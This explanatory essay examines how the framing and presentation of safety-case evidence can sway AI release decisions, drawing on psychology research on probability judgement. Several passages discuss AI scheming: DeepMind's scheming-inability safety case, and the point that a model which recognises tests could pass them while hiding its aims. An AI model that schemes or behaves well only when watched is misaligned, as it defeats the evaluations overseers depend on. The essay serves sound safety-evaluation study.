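# How the wording and presentation of safety evidence affect deployment decisions

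## What a safety case is and how it feeds a release decision

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases in its nuclear industry in 1965. The practice later spread to railways, petrochemical plants, military equipment and self-driving cars. The AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written safety cases into their safety policies. A board, an executive or a regulator uses the safety case to make the release decision, the choice of whether to deploy the system.

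Those people mostly work from documents, not from the system itself. Their decision may depend on how the evidence is described as well as how strong it is. A document can present one overall risk or a list of separate ones, describe them drily or with a story, and use percentages or words. A framing effect occurs when describing the same facts differently changes a judgement or choice. Researchers have measured such effects in medicine, engineering, rescue planning and the psychology laboratory. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varied the wording of an AI safety case and recorded the release choice, so applying findings from those fields to AI requires inference.

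### The four parts

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. (Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models.) The objective defines "safe enough", often as a number. In their illustration, a risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims that together imply it. Evidence must support each claim and can be almost anything checkable, such as test results, expert judgements, mathematical models or records of company procedure. The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds, such as who can use the system, which safeguards are running, and how much the model may improve before the developer has to write a new case.

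Unlike a folder of test results, a safety case must argue that the results are enough to show the system is safe. The reader should presume the system unsafe until convinced by that argument. Developers also publish system cards and risk reports, which can present evidence without having to argue for that conclusion. For AI, Buhl and colleagues describe four arguments a developer can make: that the model is not capable enough to do serious harm, that outside controls would stop it, that it can do harm but reliably will not, or that other AI systems have checked it. They expect early safety cases to rely on the first.

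Google DeepMind published such a case for its 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The objective was to show that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The argument was that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a working understanding of its own situation, and that Gemini lacked at least one. The evidence came from test tasks used as proxies for the two abilities. The scope was "internal deployment", meaning use inside the company.

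Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on this case for three months. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, report problems in all four parts:

- **Objective:** the case never defined "severe harm". The reviewers had to supply a definition of their own: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.
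- **Argument:** severe harm does not always take stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, and nobody had hidden anything.
- **Evidence:** the tests gave only weak support to the claim that the model would lack the two abilities in real use.
- **Scope:** "internal deployment" might have meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees.

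The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to release the model or had written it as a research exercise. They examined only one safety case and set out to show that the system was unsafe, so their findings are a poor guide to how AI safety cases fare in general. The findings do show how much readers may have to fill in, including what "severe harm" covers, and the probability they give to severe harm depends on that interpretation.

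### Who writes it, who reviews it and who decides

Usually the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and the decision-maker receives it. Buhl and colleagues suggest that an AI company could give these jobs to a safety case team, a separate review team and senior leadership. In nuclear power, rail and petrochemicals, a regulator must approve the case before granting a licence, and sometimes one regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision.

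The developer knows the system best but also has the most to gain from approval. Buhl and colleagues therefore see a role for outsiders, who might even write an opposing "risk case" for the regulator to read alongside the developer's. Feakins and colleagues object that safety authorities, including the British Ministry of Defence, have already considered and rejected risk cases. They also object more broadly that AI developers treat the safety case as something to produce at the point of release, whereas in older industries it begins with the design and lasts until the system is retired. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of engineering choices made over years, not because it did not crash in a test. If they are right, the release decision is one of many occasions for consulting the safety case.

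### Whether safety cases work

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases are effective, although practitioners mostly believe they are. They cite Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), who called the evidence base "poor" in *Safety Cases*. The main review that Habli and colleagues could find relied on published literature and interviews, and they considered the success stories from big projects little more than detailed anecdotes. Evidence is scarce partly because companies do not share their safety cases, and managers are unlikely to pay to assure the same system twice so that researchers can compare the results.

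Later studies have described safety cases without testing their effect on decisions. Liberati, Martin and Lamé (2023), in *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?*, examined 13 safety cases from a programme in nine UK hospitals and drew on 143 interviews. Senior leaders valued the documents for laying out risks across a whole system of care, but were less confident that the documents could assure them of safety, which is the purpose of a safety case. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 practitioners recruited from the researchers' own professional networks. Seventeen said that checking how far to trust a case had helped their projects, and three had also seen the checking do harm. They usually checked a case by having somebody review the document. The five earlier studies that Diemert and colleagues compare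 with their own also relied on interviews or questionnaires, and the largest had 52 respondents. Practitioners' testimony has some value as evidence, but it cannot show that decisions are better with a safety case than without one.

The evidence on safety cases for AI is no firmer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists it as "an open question" whether safety cases suit such a fast-changing technology, and raises the possibility that they create a false sense of safety, since no case can rule out risks that nobody has thought of. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that, under time pressure and with AI now drafting some of the documents, a company can end up with a coherent safety case that its decision-makers do not really understand. They designed tests of a decision-maker's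 understanding but have not yet tried them on anyone. So what Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 still seems to hold. There are now more interviews and worked examples, but no controlled comparison of decisions made with and without a safety case.

### From a probability to a yes or no

A release decision has to turn evidence that comes in degrees into a yes or no. *Rational decision making in medicine* uses a threshold for this step. Doctors have worked out the theory in detail because every day they must decide whether to treat patients who may or may not have a disease. The threshold model of the physicians Pauker and Kassirer, which *The threshold model revisited* sets out, finds the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have equal expected value. Above that probability, the doctor should treat. The threshold depends on the stakes. In the examples from *Piloting a new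 method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, a doctor may treat for malaria on a fairly modest suspicion, because malaria can kill quickly, but will want near certainty before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung.

The arithmetic carries over to release. Let *p* be the probability that a model causes serious harm if the board releases it. Let *A* be the cost of releasing a model that goes on to cause harm, and *B* the cost of refusing one that would have caused none. Each cost is the difference between what the wrong choice brings and what the right one would have brought. Then:

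expected cost of releasing = *p* × *A*

expected cost of refusing = (1 − *p*) × *B*

The two are equal when *p* = *B* / (*A* + *B*). This value is the decision threshold, the judged probability of harm above which the decision-maker refuses release. It depends only on the ratio of *A* to *B*, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. If *A* is ten times *B*, the threshold is one in eleven. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) derives this figure for emergency triage, where the worse error is missing a real emergency. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is one half. People often use one half by default, but *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) treats that habit as a convention that makes sense only when the errors are equally bad. The same paper cites a US cancer guideline that recommends preventive treatment once the predicted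 probability passes 1.7%. By the formula, that threshold implies that a missed case is about 58 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

Suppose an AI company's board releases a model only if it judges the chance of a serious misuse incident within a year to be below 10%. This threshold implies that the board considers a wrongful release nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Surgeons often use the same 10% threshold when deciding whether to operate on suspected tumours. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) explains that this means accepting up to nine operations on benign tumours for every malignant one removed. Similarly, the board accepts blocking up to nine harmless models for each harmful one it stops. Test results can't determine whether nine is the right number, because that is a question about values.

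Ten per cent would be far too lax for the kind of catastrophe Buhl and colleagues have in mind. Under the same formula, their limit of one in ten million implies that a wrongful release is about ten million times as bad as a wrongful refusal. The board's figure makes the arithmetic easy. The board's rule is also simpler than real practice, since AI companies mostly base their limits on what a model can do rather than on the probability of harm, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*.

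Suppose a board counts a wrongful refusal as a loss of 1 unit and a wrongful release as a loss of 9. If it judges the chance of an incident to be 8%, the expected loss is 0.72 from releasing and 0.92 from refusing, so it releases. At 12% the figures are 1.08 and 0.88, so it refuses. The board can set the two losses before any document arrives, but it has to estimate the chance of an incident from the safety case, and this is the main point at which wording can affect the decision. (An alarming passage might also change the board's view of how bad an incident would be, and so shift the probability at which it refuses.) The effect of wording depends on the board's initial estimate. A description that raises the estimate from 8% to 12% reverses the decision, but one that raises it from 1% to 3% does not, even though it triples the judged risk.

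### Same event, different words

Probability theory assigns probabilities to events, so two descriptions of the same event should receive the same probability. This requirement is called extensionality, and experimenters use it as the standard for testing the effects of wording.

Suppose the board reads the phrase "a serious misuse incident within a year", puts the chance at 7% and releases the model. Had it read "a serious misuse incident within a year, whether through a cyberattack, a fraud, a biological weapon or any other means", it would have put the chance at 13% and refused. Both phrases cover exactly the same incidents, because "any other means" includes everything the list leaves out. Support theory, a psychological account of how people judge probabilities, predicts this kind of inconsistency.

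Extensionality tests only whether judgements are consistent. It shows that 7% and 13% cannot both be right, but not which, if either, is correct. If the true chance is 13%, the longer description led the board to the correct estimate. The standard also assumes that the reader can see that the descriptions match. Someone who does not know that two technical names refer to the same failure lacks information, which is a different fault from judging one known event in two ways.

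Real documents are more complicated than this because writers choose what to mention, and readers know it. Suppose a board thinks there is a 20% chance that the developer's testers found a problem involving attacks on water-treatment plants. It puts the chance of an incident at 20% if they did and 5% if they did not, or 8% overall, and plans to release. Suppose also that writers mention water plants 90% of the time when testers have found a problem and 30% of the time when they have not. If the safety case mentions these attacks, the board should raise its estimate that testers found a problem to about 43% and its estimate of an incident to about 11%, which leads it to refuse release. If the safety case does not mention them, the board should lower its estimate of an incident to between 5% and 6%.

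That change of mind is reasonable. The event is the same as before, but the board has learned from the wording something about what the testers probably found, and it should take that into account. This inference depends on the writer's candour. A developer bent on approval might mention only the dangers it can easily rebut, in which case a mention should reassure the board or leave its view unchanged.

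Pure rewording gives the reader nothing new to infer. One way to approximate it is to remove the writer's choice of what to mention. If a regulator's template requires every developer to include a line on water plants, the line will appear whatever the testers found. A board that already knew about the danger and the template would learn nothing new from it. If the board's estimate still rose from 8% to 11%, the wording would have caused the increase.

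## How readers weigh strong and weak evidence

A test result should change a board's mind only so far as a safe system would be likelier than an unsafe one to produce it. Statisticians measure this with the likelihood ratio: the probability of the evidence if the system is safe, divided by its probability if the system is unsafe. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, the reader multiplies the odds by this ratio:

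odds of safety after the evidence = odds of safety before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a test result is how many times more likely that result is from a safe system than from an unsafe one. A ratio of 20 is strong evidence of safety. A test that every system passes, safe or unsafe, has a ratio of 1 and provides no evidence, even if the developer runs it ten thousand times.

### "No failures observed"

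Suppose a developer makes 300 independent attempts to get a model to help with a cyberattack, and the model refuses every time. A model that fails in a proportion *p* of attempts would refuse all 300 with probability (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That probability is 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. When there are no failures, this bound is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. If the model refused all of 3,000 attempts, the bound would be about 0.1%, but the developer could truthfully write "no failures observed" in both cases.

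The difference between weak and strong evidence can decide whether a model is released. Suppose a board thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. A dangerous model fails once in 1,000 attempts on average and will go on to cause a serious incident, while a safe one never fails and will cause none. A dangerous model would get through 300 attempts without failing 74% of the time, so seeing no failures lowers the board's estimate only to about 16%. It would get through 3,000 attempts just 5% of the time, so seeing no failures lowers the estimate to about 1%. If the board requires an estimate below 10%, it should refuse release after 300 attempts without a failure and approve it after 3,000.

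These figures hold only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the 3,000 attempts are slight variations on ten prompts, the board may learn little more from them than from ten attempts. The board also can't tell from the phrase "no failures observed" whether the trials meet these conditions.

### Strength and weight

The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky published the best-known account of how people judge the strength and weight of evidence in 1992. They proposed that people pay too much attention to strength, which is how extreme the evidence is, and too little to weight, which is how much of it there is or how reliable it is. In a letter of recommendation, the warmth of the praise is strength and the credibility of the writer is weight. Two safety tests with a failure rate of zero have the same strength, but if one has ten times as many trials, it has more weight.

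*Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990), a report to the US Air Force, includes a draft of their article. In the main experiment, 16 Stanford students imagined spinning a coin that lands on one side three times out of five, without knowing which side. They saw 12 samples of 3 to 33 spins, each with more heads than tails, and judged the probability that the coin favoured heads. The student whose answers were closest to correct would win $20.

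The correct answer depends only on how many more heads there are than tails. Each head multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Three heads and no tails therefore give odds of 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, and so do ten heads and seven tails. The students saw these samples very differently:

| Heads and tails | Correct probability | Students' median answer |
|---|---|---|
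| 3 and 0 | 77% | 85% |
| 6 and 3 | 77% | 66.9% |
| 10 and 7 | 77% | 59.5% |
| 5 and 0 | 88% | 92.5% |
| 19 and 14 | 88% | 60% |

The proportion of heads and the sample size should have counted equally on Griffin and Tversky's scale, but the students gave the proportion nearly six times as much weight. Griffin and Tversky therefore predicted that people will be overconfident when a small body of evidence strongly favors one conclusion, and underconfident when a large body of evidence only slightly favors one. The underconfidence was much larger in these samples. The students' confidence was 8 points too high for three heads in a row and 28 points too low for 19 heads and 14 tails.

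If a board reads test results in the same way, it will trust 300 clean trials too much and may trust a large, imperfect test too little. Three failures in 30,000 trials put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.026%, nearly forty times lower than the bound from 300 clean trials, but "three failures" sounds worse than "no failures". This is an inference from 16 students' judgments about an imaginary coin, although the general idea has some support outside such puzzles. *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets* (Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2001) reports two experiments in laboratory markets that traced the influence of strength and weight from traders' confidence to their trades and the resulting prices.

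Another of Griffin and Tversky's experiments tested more directly whether people use the likelihood ratio. Fifty students learned that a foreign coin had landed heads in 7 of 12 spins, and judged how likely it was to be a type that lands heads 60% of the time. When the only other possibility was a type that lands heads half the time, the correct answer was 54% and the median answer was 55%. When the other type landed heads only a quarter of the time, the correct answer rose to 95%, but the median answer rose only to 65%. The students considered how well the spins fitted the type they were asked about, but largely ignored how badly the spins fitted the alternative.

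A reader of a safety case can make the mistake of asking only whether the results look like those of a safe model. A scheming model that recognised the test might behave just as well. If so, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and even excellent results should barely change the reader's confidence that the model is safe.

Readers can also give too little weight to what they knew beforehand. Griffin and Tversky told 40 students how likely each of several coins was to favour heads before showing them any spins. With a starting probability of 90%, five heads in ten spins should have left the estimate at 90%, but the median answer was 60%. With a starting probability of 10%, seven heads in ten should have raised it to 36%, but the median answer was again 60%. Griffin and Tversky cite a 1980 study by the economist David Grether in which both experts and non-experts made this kind of error, whether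 or not they were paid for accuracy. For a release decision, the starting probability might come from the record of earlier models.

### Adding weak evidence to strong

Most safety cases contain many pieces of evidence of uneven quality. When the pieces are independent, the reader should multiply their likelihood ratios. The 300 clean trials in the example above have a ratio of about 1.35 and the 3,000 have a ratio of about 20, so a reader who had both should use a combined ratio of about 27. An irrelevant fact has a ratio of 1 and should make no difference. By this arithmetic, weak but favourable evidence always strengthens the case a little.

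Irrelevant information often makes people respond less strongly to relevant evidence. The psychologists Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley demonstrated this in 1981 and called it the dilution effect. *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) describes one of their tasks, in which people predicted a student's grades from the number of hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31. They made confident predictions from the hours alone. When they also learned something irrelevant, such as how many plants he kept, their predictions moved back towards the average, sometimes dramatically. In another task, people became less confident that a man was a child abuser after learning that he managed a hardware store. Dilution can therefore weaken a warning as well as a reassurance. This suggests that a single alarming test result may worry a board less if it appears among pages of harmless background.

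*Dilution Effects in Perceptual Information Integration* (Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) describes a 1975 study by James Shanteau that gives a cleaner demonstration, because the correct answer is known. An experimenter drew beads from one of two boxes, one with 70% white beads and the other with 30%. After two white beads, people estimated on average a 69.3% chance that the beads came from the mostly white box. The next two beads, one white and one red, cancelled out as evidence, but the average estimate fell to 64.0%. It fell to 60.6% after another such pair. The correct answer was about 84% throughout, so people were too cautious at the start and became more so with each uninformative pair.

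Researchers disagree about why this happens. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes part of it to the rules of everyday conversation, in which people assume that a speaker who mentions something thinks it relevant, so they try to use it. Based on two experiments, Peters and Rothbart argue instead in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect* that an extra detail weakens a prediction when it makes the person a worse match for the category in the reader's mind, such as "lazy student". A detail that suits the category can remove the effect or even strengthen the prediction. If they are right, adding irrelevant details to a document does not always weaken its evidence, and details that fit a reader's picture of a careful developer might make the evidence seem better than it is.

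Conversation cannot fully explain dilution, because Hotaling and colleagues found it with evidence that contained no words. They had 19 students sort computer-blended faces into two families. The top and bottom halves of each face could give strong or weak clues to the same family. Students were less accurate with a strong half and a weak half together than with the strong half alone, particularly when the halves were set side by side with a gap. But they were more accurate with two weak halves than with one. Simple averaging would not produce that gain, so the students seem to have combined the evidence properly some of the time.

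In an experiment by Tetlock and Boettger, having to justify their predictions led people to use more of the information they were given, but not to judge better which of it was useful. The participants were 160 undergraduates who predicted students' grades, and some expected to justify their predictions to others. The irrelevant facts they saw included that the student was cheerful and played tennis or racquetball a few times a month. At least 80% of people in a separate group had rated each of these facts as worthless for predicting grades. The irrelevant facts diluted the predictions of accountable participants more than those of the others. Accountable participants were not simply being cautious, because they also responded more strongly to additional relevant evidence.

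Each condition had only ten students, and in Tetlock's earlier experiments accountability had reduced other errors, including overconfidence. Still, the result is a concern for release decisions, because boards and regulators are accountable and their documents are long.

### The presenter's paradox

Writers tend not to anticipate that adding weak evidence to strong evidence can make their case less persuasive. Across seven studies, Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz (2012), in *The Presenter's Paradox*, found that people preparing a presentation include every favourable item they have because they assume more is better, whereas their audience tends to average the items. If a reader scores one piece of evidence at 9 out of 10 and another at 3, the total is 12 but the average is only 6, so the second item lowers the reader's opinion of the whole even though the presenter believes it has helped.

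In one study, people would pay $65.48 more for an iPod Touch alone than for the same iPod with a free song download, according to the marketing firm ConversionXL. Presenters were still willing to pay extra to add items that made buyers value a package less. ConversionXL notes that most of the individual studies had very few participants, so the exact size of the iPod gap is unreliable. It also lists similar findings for hotels, scholarships, littering penalties and public-service lists of reasons. The lists of reasons are the most similar to a safety case, but their readers are not trained reviewers with a duty to examine each item.

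The paradox would give a developer a reason to leave out its weaker tests. Omitting them might make the safety case more persuasive, but it would also deprive the board of evidence that a reviewer may particularly want to see, such as a weak test that the model passed narrowly.

### When a weak argument backfires

In the dilution experiments, people had strong evidence before they received weak evidence. Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman (2011) found that weak evidence can lower belief even when people have no strong evidence, which they called the weak evidence effect. People who receive one weak argument for a prediction can think the prediction less likely than people who receive no argument, according to the researchers' university (Brown University, 2011).

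For one question in an experiment, people estimated how likely it was that at least a fifth of US cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. Some also read that a bill passed by the Senate would give buyers a $250 tax credit. According to *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, a post on the forum LessWrong, those people gave lower estimates, although others who saw only the sentence about the credit rated it as evidence in favour. *The ''Weak Evidence Effect''* (Scharfenberg, 2011) describes another experiment, in which 98 people considered the US House elections about a month before the 2010 midterms. Some of them first read that a Republican candidate in Colorado had won a newspaper's endorsement, which also made a Republican victory seem less likely.

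Fernbach told Good Morning America that this happens because people concentrate on the evidence in front of them and neglect everything else they know. Someone thinking about a $250 tax credit may forget about fuel prices and better batteries. Fernbach also said that all five experiments asked for quick, intuitive judgements, like those people make when shopping. A board with several weeks to study a safety case has more opportunity to remember what else its members know.

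There is also a good argument that the readers were being sensible. If an advocate offers only a weak argument, you can reasonably suspect that there is no better one. For example, a job reference that praises only the applicant's handwriting suggests that the referee had nothing better to say. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) turned this argument into a mathematical model in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* and tested it with a game called the Stick Contest.

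In the game, two contestants can see five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, and a judge cannot. One contestant wins if the judge decides the average is above five inches, and the other wins if the judge decides it is below. Each may show the judge one stick. Suppose the contestant arguing for a high average shows a six-inch stick. Taken at face value, the stick is slight evidence for a high average. But if this contestant would always show the longest stick, the other four must be six inches or shorter, so the average is probably below five.

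Barnett and colleagues analysed the answers of 723 people, who first said which stick they would expect each contestant to show and then acted as the judge. Of these, 485 (67%) expected contestants to show their strongest evidence first. When they saw a weak stick, their average belief in the contestant's side fell to 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral. The other 238 did not have this expectation, and so had no reason to lower their belief. Their average was 50.1, which means the weak stick had practically no effect on them.

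This is a convincing defence of readers who face an advocate, such as a developer seeking approval. If a developer with a large testing budget offers only 300 clean trials, the board may fairly wonder what happened in its other tests. But the defence does not excuse every case of dilution. Shanteau's beads came out of a box at random, so nobody was choosing them to persuade anyone. The defence also does not cover a weak test that a regulator's template requires from every developer, since the board can infer nothing from its inclusion. Barnett and colleagues accept that their account can be true alongside explanations like Fernbach's.

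### Putting a number on confidence

If readers tend to overlook the weight of evidence, developers could try stating it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried this on part of a safety case about cyber misuse. Its main claim was that deploying the model would not pose unacceptable cyber risk. That claim rested on two others: that the model would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks, and that it posed no risk of new kinds of attack. The researchers wanted to know how confident a reader would have to be in each part of the argument to be confident in the conclusion.

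The fragment studied had seven parts, all of which had to hold. Multiplying the confidence in each part, as if the parts were independent, gave almost the same answer as adding up the doubts. By either method, a reader needs to be about 99.3% confident in every part to be 95% confident in the conclusion. If the reader is only 95% confident in each part, confidence in the conclusion drops to about 70% by multiplication and 65% by adding doubts.

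Averaging would be dangerous when a safety case depends on a chain of steps that must all hold, because it would overstate the strength of the case. If seven independent steps each have a 95% chance of holding, the average is 95%, but the chance that they all hold is closer to 70%. Averaging has the opposite effect on a list of separate reasons for the same conclusion, since adding a weak reason lowers the average. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers of safety cases overvalue chains in this way, but the presenter's paradox gives some reason to expect it.

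Barrett and colleagues found the numbers hard to obtain and to satisfy. Some parts of the argument require judgements about future events, such as what attackers will manage to do with the model, and an outsider cannot easily reproduce a developer's subjective estimates of these. The researchers therefore tried a version of the Delphi method, a structured way of collecting expert estimates, with language models in place of the experts. This makes the procedure easier to repeat, but the estimates can still be wrong.

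They also expected 99.3% confidence to be very difficult to reach for any part that depends on the future, and a full safety case has many more than seven parts. With 70 necessary parts, the same arithmetic would require about 99.93% for each. Separate lines of argument for the same claim could make the target easier to reach. Barrett and colleagues left open whether any practical method can deliver the confidence that catastrophic risks would demand. They still recommended the exercise, because looking for doubts improves the safety case even when the final number is shaky. (They also suggested showing confidence to executives in pictures more than in text.)

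The developer can also choose between claiming that the system poses no cyber risk and claiming only that the chance of losses above a certain amount is below a certain percentage. The bolder claim is harder to support, so confidence in it should be lower. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecast, where "sunny tomorrow" is the claim and the forecaster's record of being right 19 times in 20 is the confidence. Griffin and Tversky's results suggest that readers will give too much weight to the bold claim and too little to the record behind it.

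Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, propose a format that keeps the amount of evidence visible. It gives each claim three numbers that add up to one: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With *r* favourable observations and *s* unfavourable ones, the usual formulas are:

belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

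disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

Three successes in three trials give a belief of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.4. Uncertainty falls to about 0.007 after 300 successes in 300 trials and to about 0.0007 after 3,000 in 3,000. A reader who sees only the success rate would see 100% in all three cases. Herd and colleagues demonstrate the method on a worked example but do not test it on readers, so it has yet to be shown that the uncertainty figure would change anyone's judgement.

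Briscese and List (2026), in *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, set out a plan to test directly whether it helps to tell officials how reliable a study is. In their earlier work, officials who saw that a popular savings incentive had no effect became less optimistic about it, but also less willing to fund further experiments. They might have disliked the result or doubted the study.

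To separate these explanations, the plan calls for 100 to 300 people who run US state savings programmes. All read about an experiment that tried to raise retirement saving by sending employees letters about what their colleagues saved. A control group does not learn the result. A second group learns that the letters made no difference. A third learns this too and also reads a short explanation of why the study is reliable, covering its random assignment, sample size and publication in a leading journal.

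The officials then divide an imaginary $100,000 budget between new trials and other uses. They also divide 100 lottery tickets between two prizes: help with evaluating one of their own programmes and a $1,000 donation to charity. Choosing how to fund research is quite different from approving a hazardous system. But the second and third groups see the same result and differ only in what they learn about its reliability, so comparing them would show whether stating reliability explicitly changes what officials do.

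## Support theory and the effect of listing the ways a system could fail

People's estimate of a risk can depend on whether they judge it as a whole or in parts. In one experiment, participants put the probability that an American death was from natural causes at 58%. Other participants judged narrower causes and gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to all other natural causes, a total of 73%. Every natural death belongs to exactly one of those three groups, so the two figures should have been equal.

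Psychologists call this pattern subadditivity: people give the whole a lower probability than the sum of the probabilities they give its parts. In the best-known explanation, *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "Death from natural causes" and "death from heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" refer to the same deaths, but a person may see more evidence for the longer description and so give it a higher probability.

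### How the theory works

Each description, or hypothesis, has a level of support, which is the strength of evidence a person perceives for it. That evidence can be a statistic, such as a city's murder rate, or only an impression, such as how closely a student fits the stereotype of an engineer. When a person knows that exactly one of two hypotheses is true, the judged probability of A is its share of the total support:

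P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A has a support of 30 and B has 10, the person should judge A to be 75% likely. Doubling both numbers doesn't change this judgment, because it depends only on their ratio. A is the focal hypothesis, the possibility whose probability the person is judging. When B is simply "not A", it is the residual hypothesis. It covers every other possibility, and people usually leave it undescribed.

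A packed description, such as "homicide", names an event as a whole without listing its forms. Unpacking replaces it with a list of the specific ways the event could happen, such as "homicide by an acquaintance or homicide by a stranger". Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, use this example to set out the theory's central assumption. If H is the packed description and H₁ and H₂ are its two forms, then:

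s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂)

The left-hand inequality means that a list gives an event at least as much support as a packed description does. The right-hand inequality, which Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky added in 1997, means that judging each item separately gives at least as much total support as judging the whole list at once.

Either inequality could matter in a release decision. If a board reads "misuse through a cyberattack, a fraud or a biological weapon" and gives one overall estimate, only the left-hand inequality applies, and the estimate may be higher than if the board had read only "misuse". If a company asks three teams to assess one kind of misuse each and then adds up their estimates, the right-hand inequality applies too, and the total may be higher still.

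### Reminding and salience

Under support theory, a list might increase support for two reasons. It may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or it may make possibilities they already had in mind more prominent in their thinking. The reminder is useful to the reader, but the added prominence may only change how large a familiar danger seems.

In *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai describe an experiment by Rottenstreich and Tversky. One group read about a criminal trial and judged the probability that it would not end in a guilty verdict. Another group judged the probability of "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury". The second group's median estimate was higher, perhaps because some people in the first group had forgotten that juries can fail to agree.

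Hadjichristidis and his colleagues also looked for direct signs that listing examples reminds people of possibilities. Their own experiments, with 1,115 people in all, compared different lists for the same event. For example, some participants judged the chance that an Italian businessman would travel to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city", while others were given Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki as the examples. Lists of varied examples generally led to higher estimates than lists of similar ones. In one experiment with 494 people, which asked about events other than the businessman's trip, the gap was equivalent to about 5 percentage points.

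The participants in that experiment then had 45 seconds to name as many other examples as they could. Those who had read the varied list named about as many as the rest, from slightly more categories (an average of 3.0, against 2.8). Neither the number of examples nor the number of categories explained the higher estimates. Because participants named the examples after giving their estimates, the examples are an imperfect record of what they had in mind while estimating, but the results don't support the idea that reminding caused the effect.

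If the finding carries over to AI, listing a cyberattack, a fraud and a biological weapon would alarm a board more than listing three kinds of cyberattack, even if both lists ended with "or any other means".

### Doctors' estimates

*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) tested the theory on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford, who have to judge probabilities at work. The doctors read a short case about a 22-year-old actress who had come to the emergency department with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a list that also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. All the doctors knew that the patient had only one condition and that their answers should add up to 100%.

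Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. Those with the long list gave the three extra diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although these cover the same illnesses. Because the answers had to add up to 100%, other estimates had to fall, and the average for gastroenteritis dropped from 31% to 16% even though its description was unchanged. Few of the doctors are likely to have forgotten about appendicitis, which typically causes pain in that place, so salience probably explains part of the effect.

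Forgetting is an even less likely explanation for the next result. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University about a 67-year-old retired farmer who was in hospital after a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of one outcome, knowing that others were estimating different ones. The averages were:

- 14% for dying in hospital
- 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year
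- 55% for living between one and ten years
- 69% for living more than ten years.

Exactly one of these must happen, yet the averages total 164%. No physician needs reminding that a patient might live for another five years.

To test whether people overestimate any possibility they are asked about, the researchers gave the same case to 149 medical students in Toronto. Half estimated the probability that the farmer would survive his stay in hospital, and half the probability that he would die there. The average estimates were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%, so asking about a possibility was not enough to inflate its estimate. The excess appeared only when the alternative included several possibilities that the question didn't specify.

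Support theory predicts this result because, in the theory, P(A, B) and P(B, A) always add up to 100%. This property, called binary complementarity, does not always hold in practice. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found some pairs of judgements that totalled more than 100% and others that totalled less. The answer scale may also help produce totals of 100%. *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity* argues that asking for a number from 0 to 100 leads people to divide the scale between two possibilities, which draws their attention to the alternative. If so, a board that decides on a general feeling of confidence, without a written number, may neglect the alternative more than these experiments suggest.

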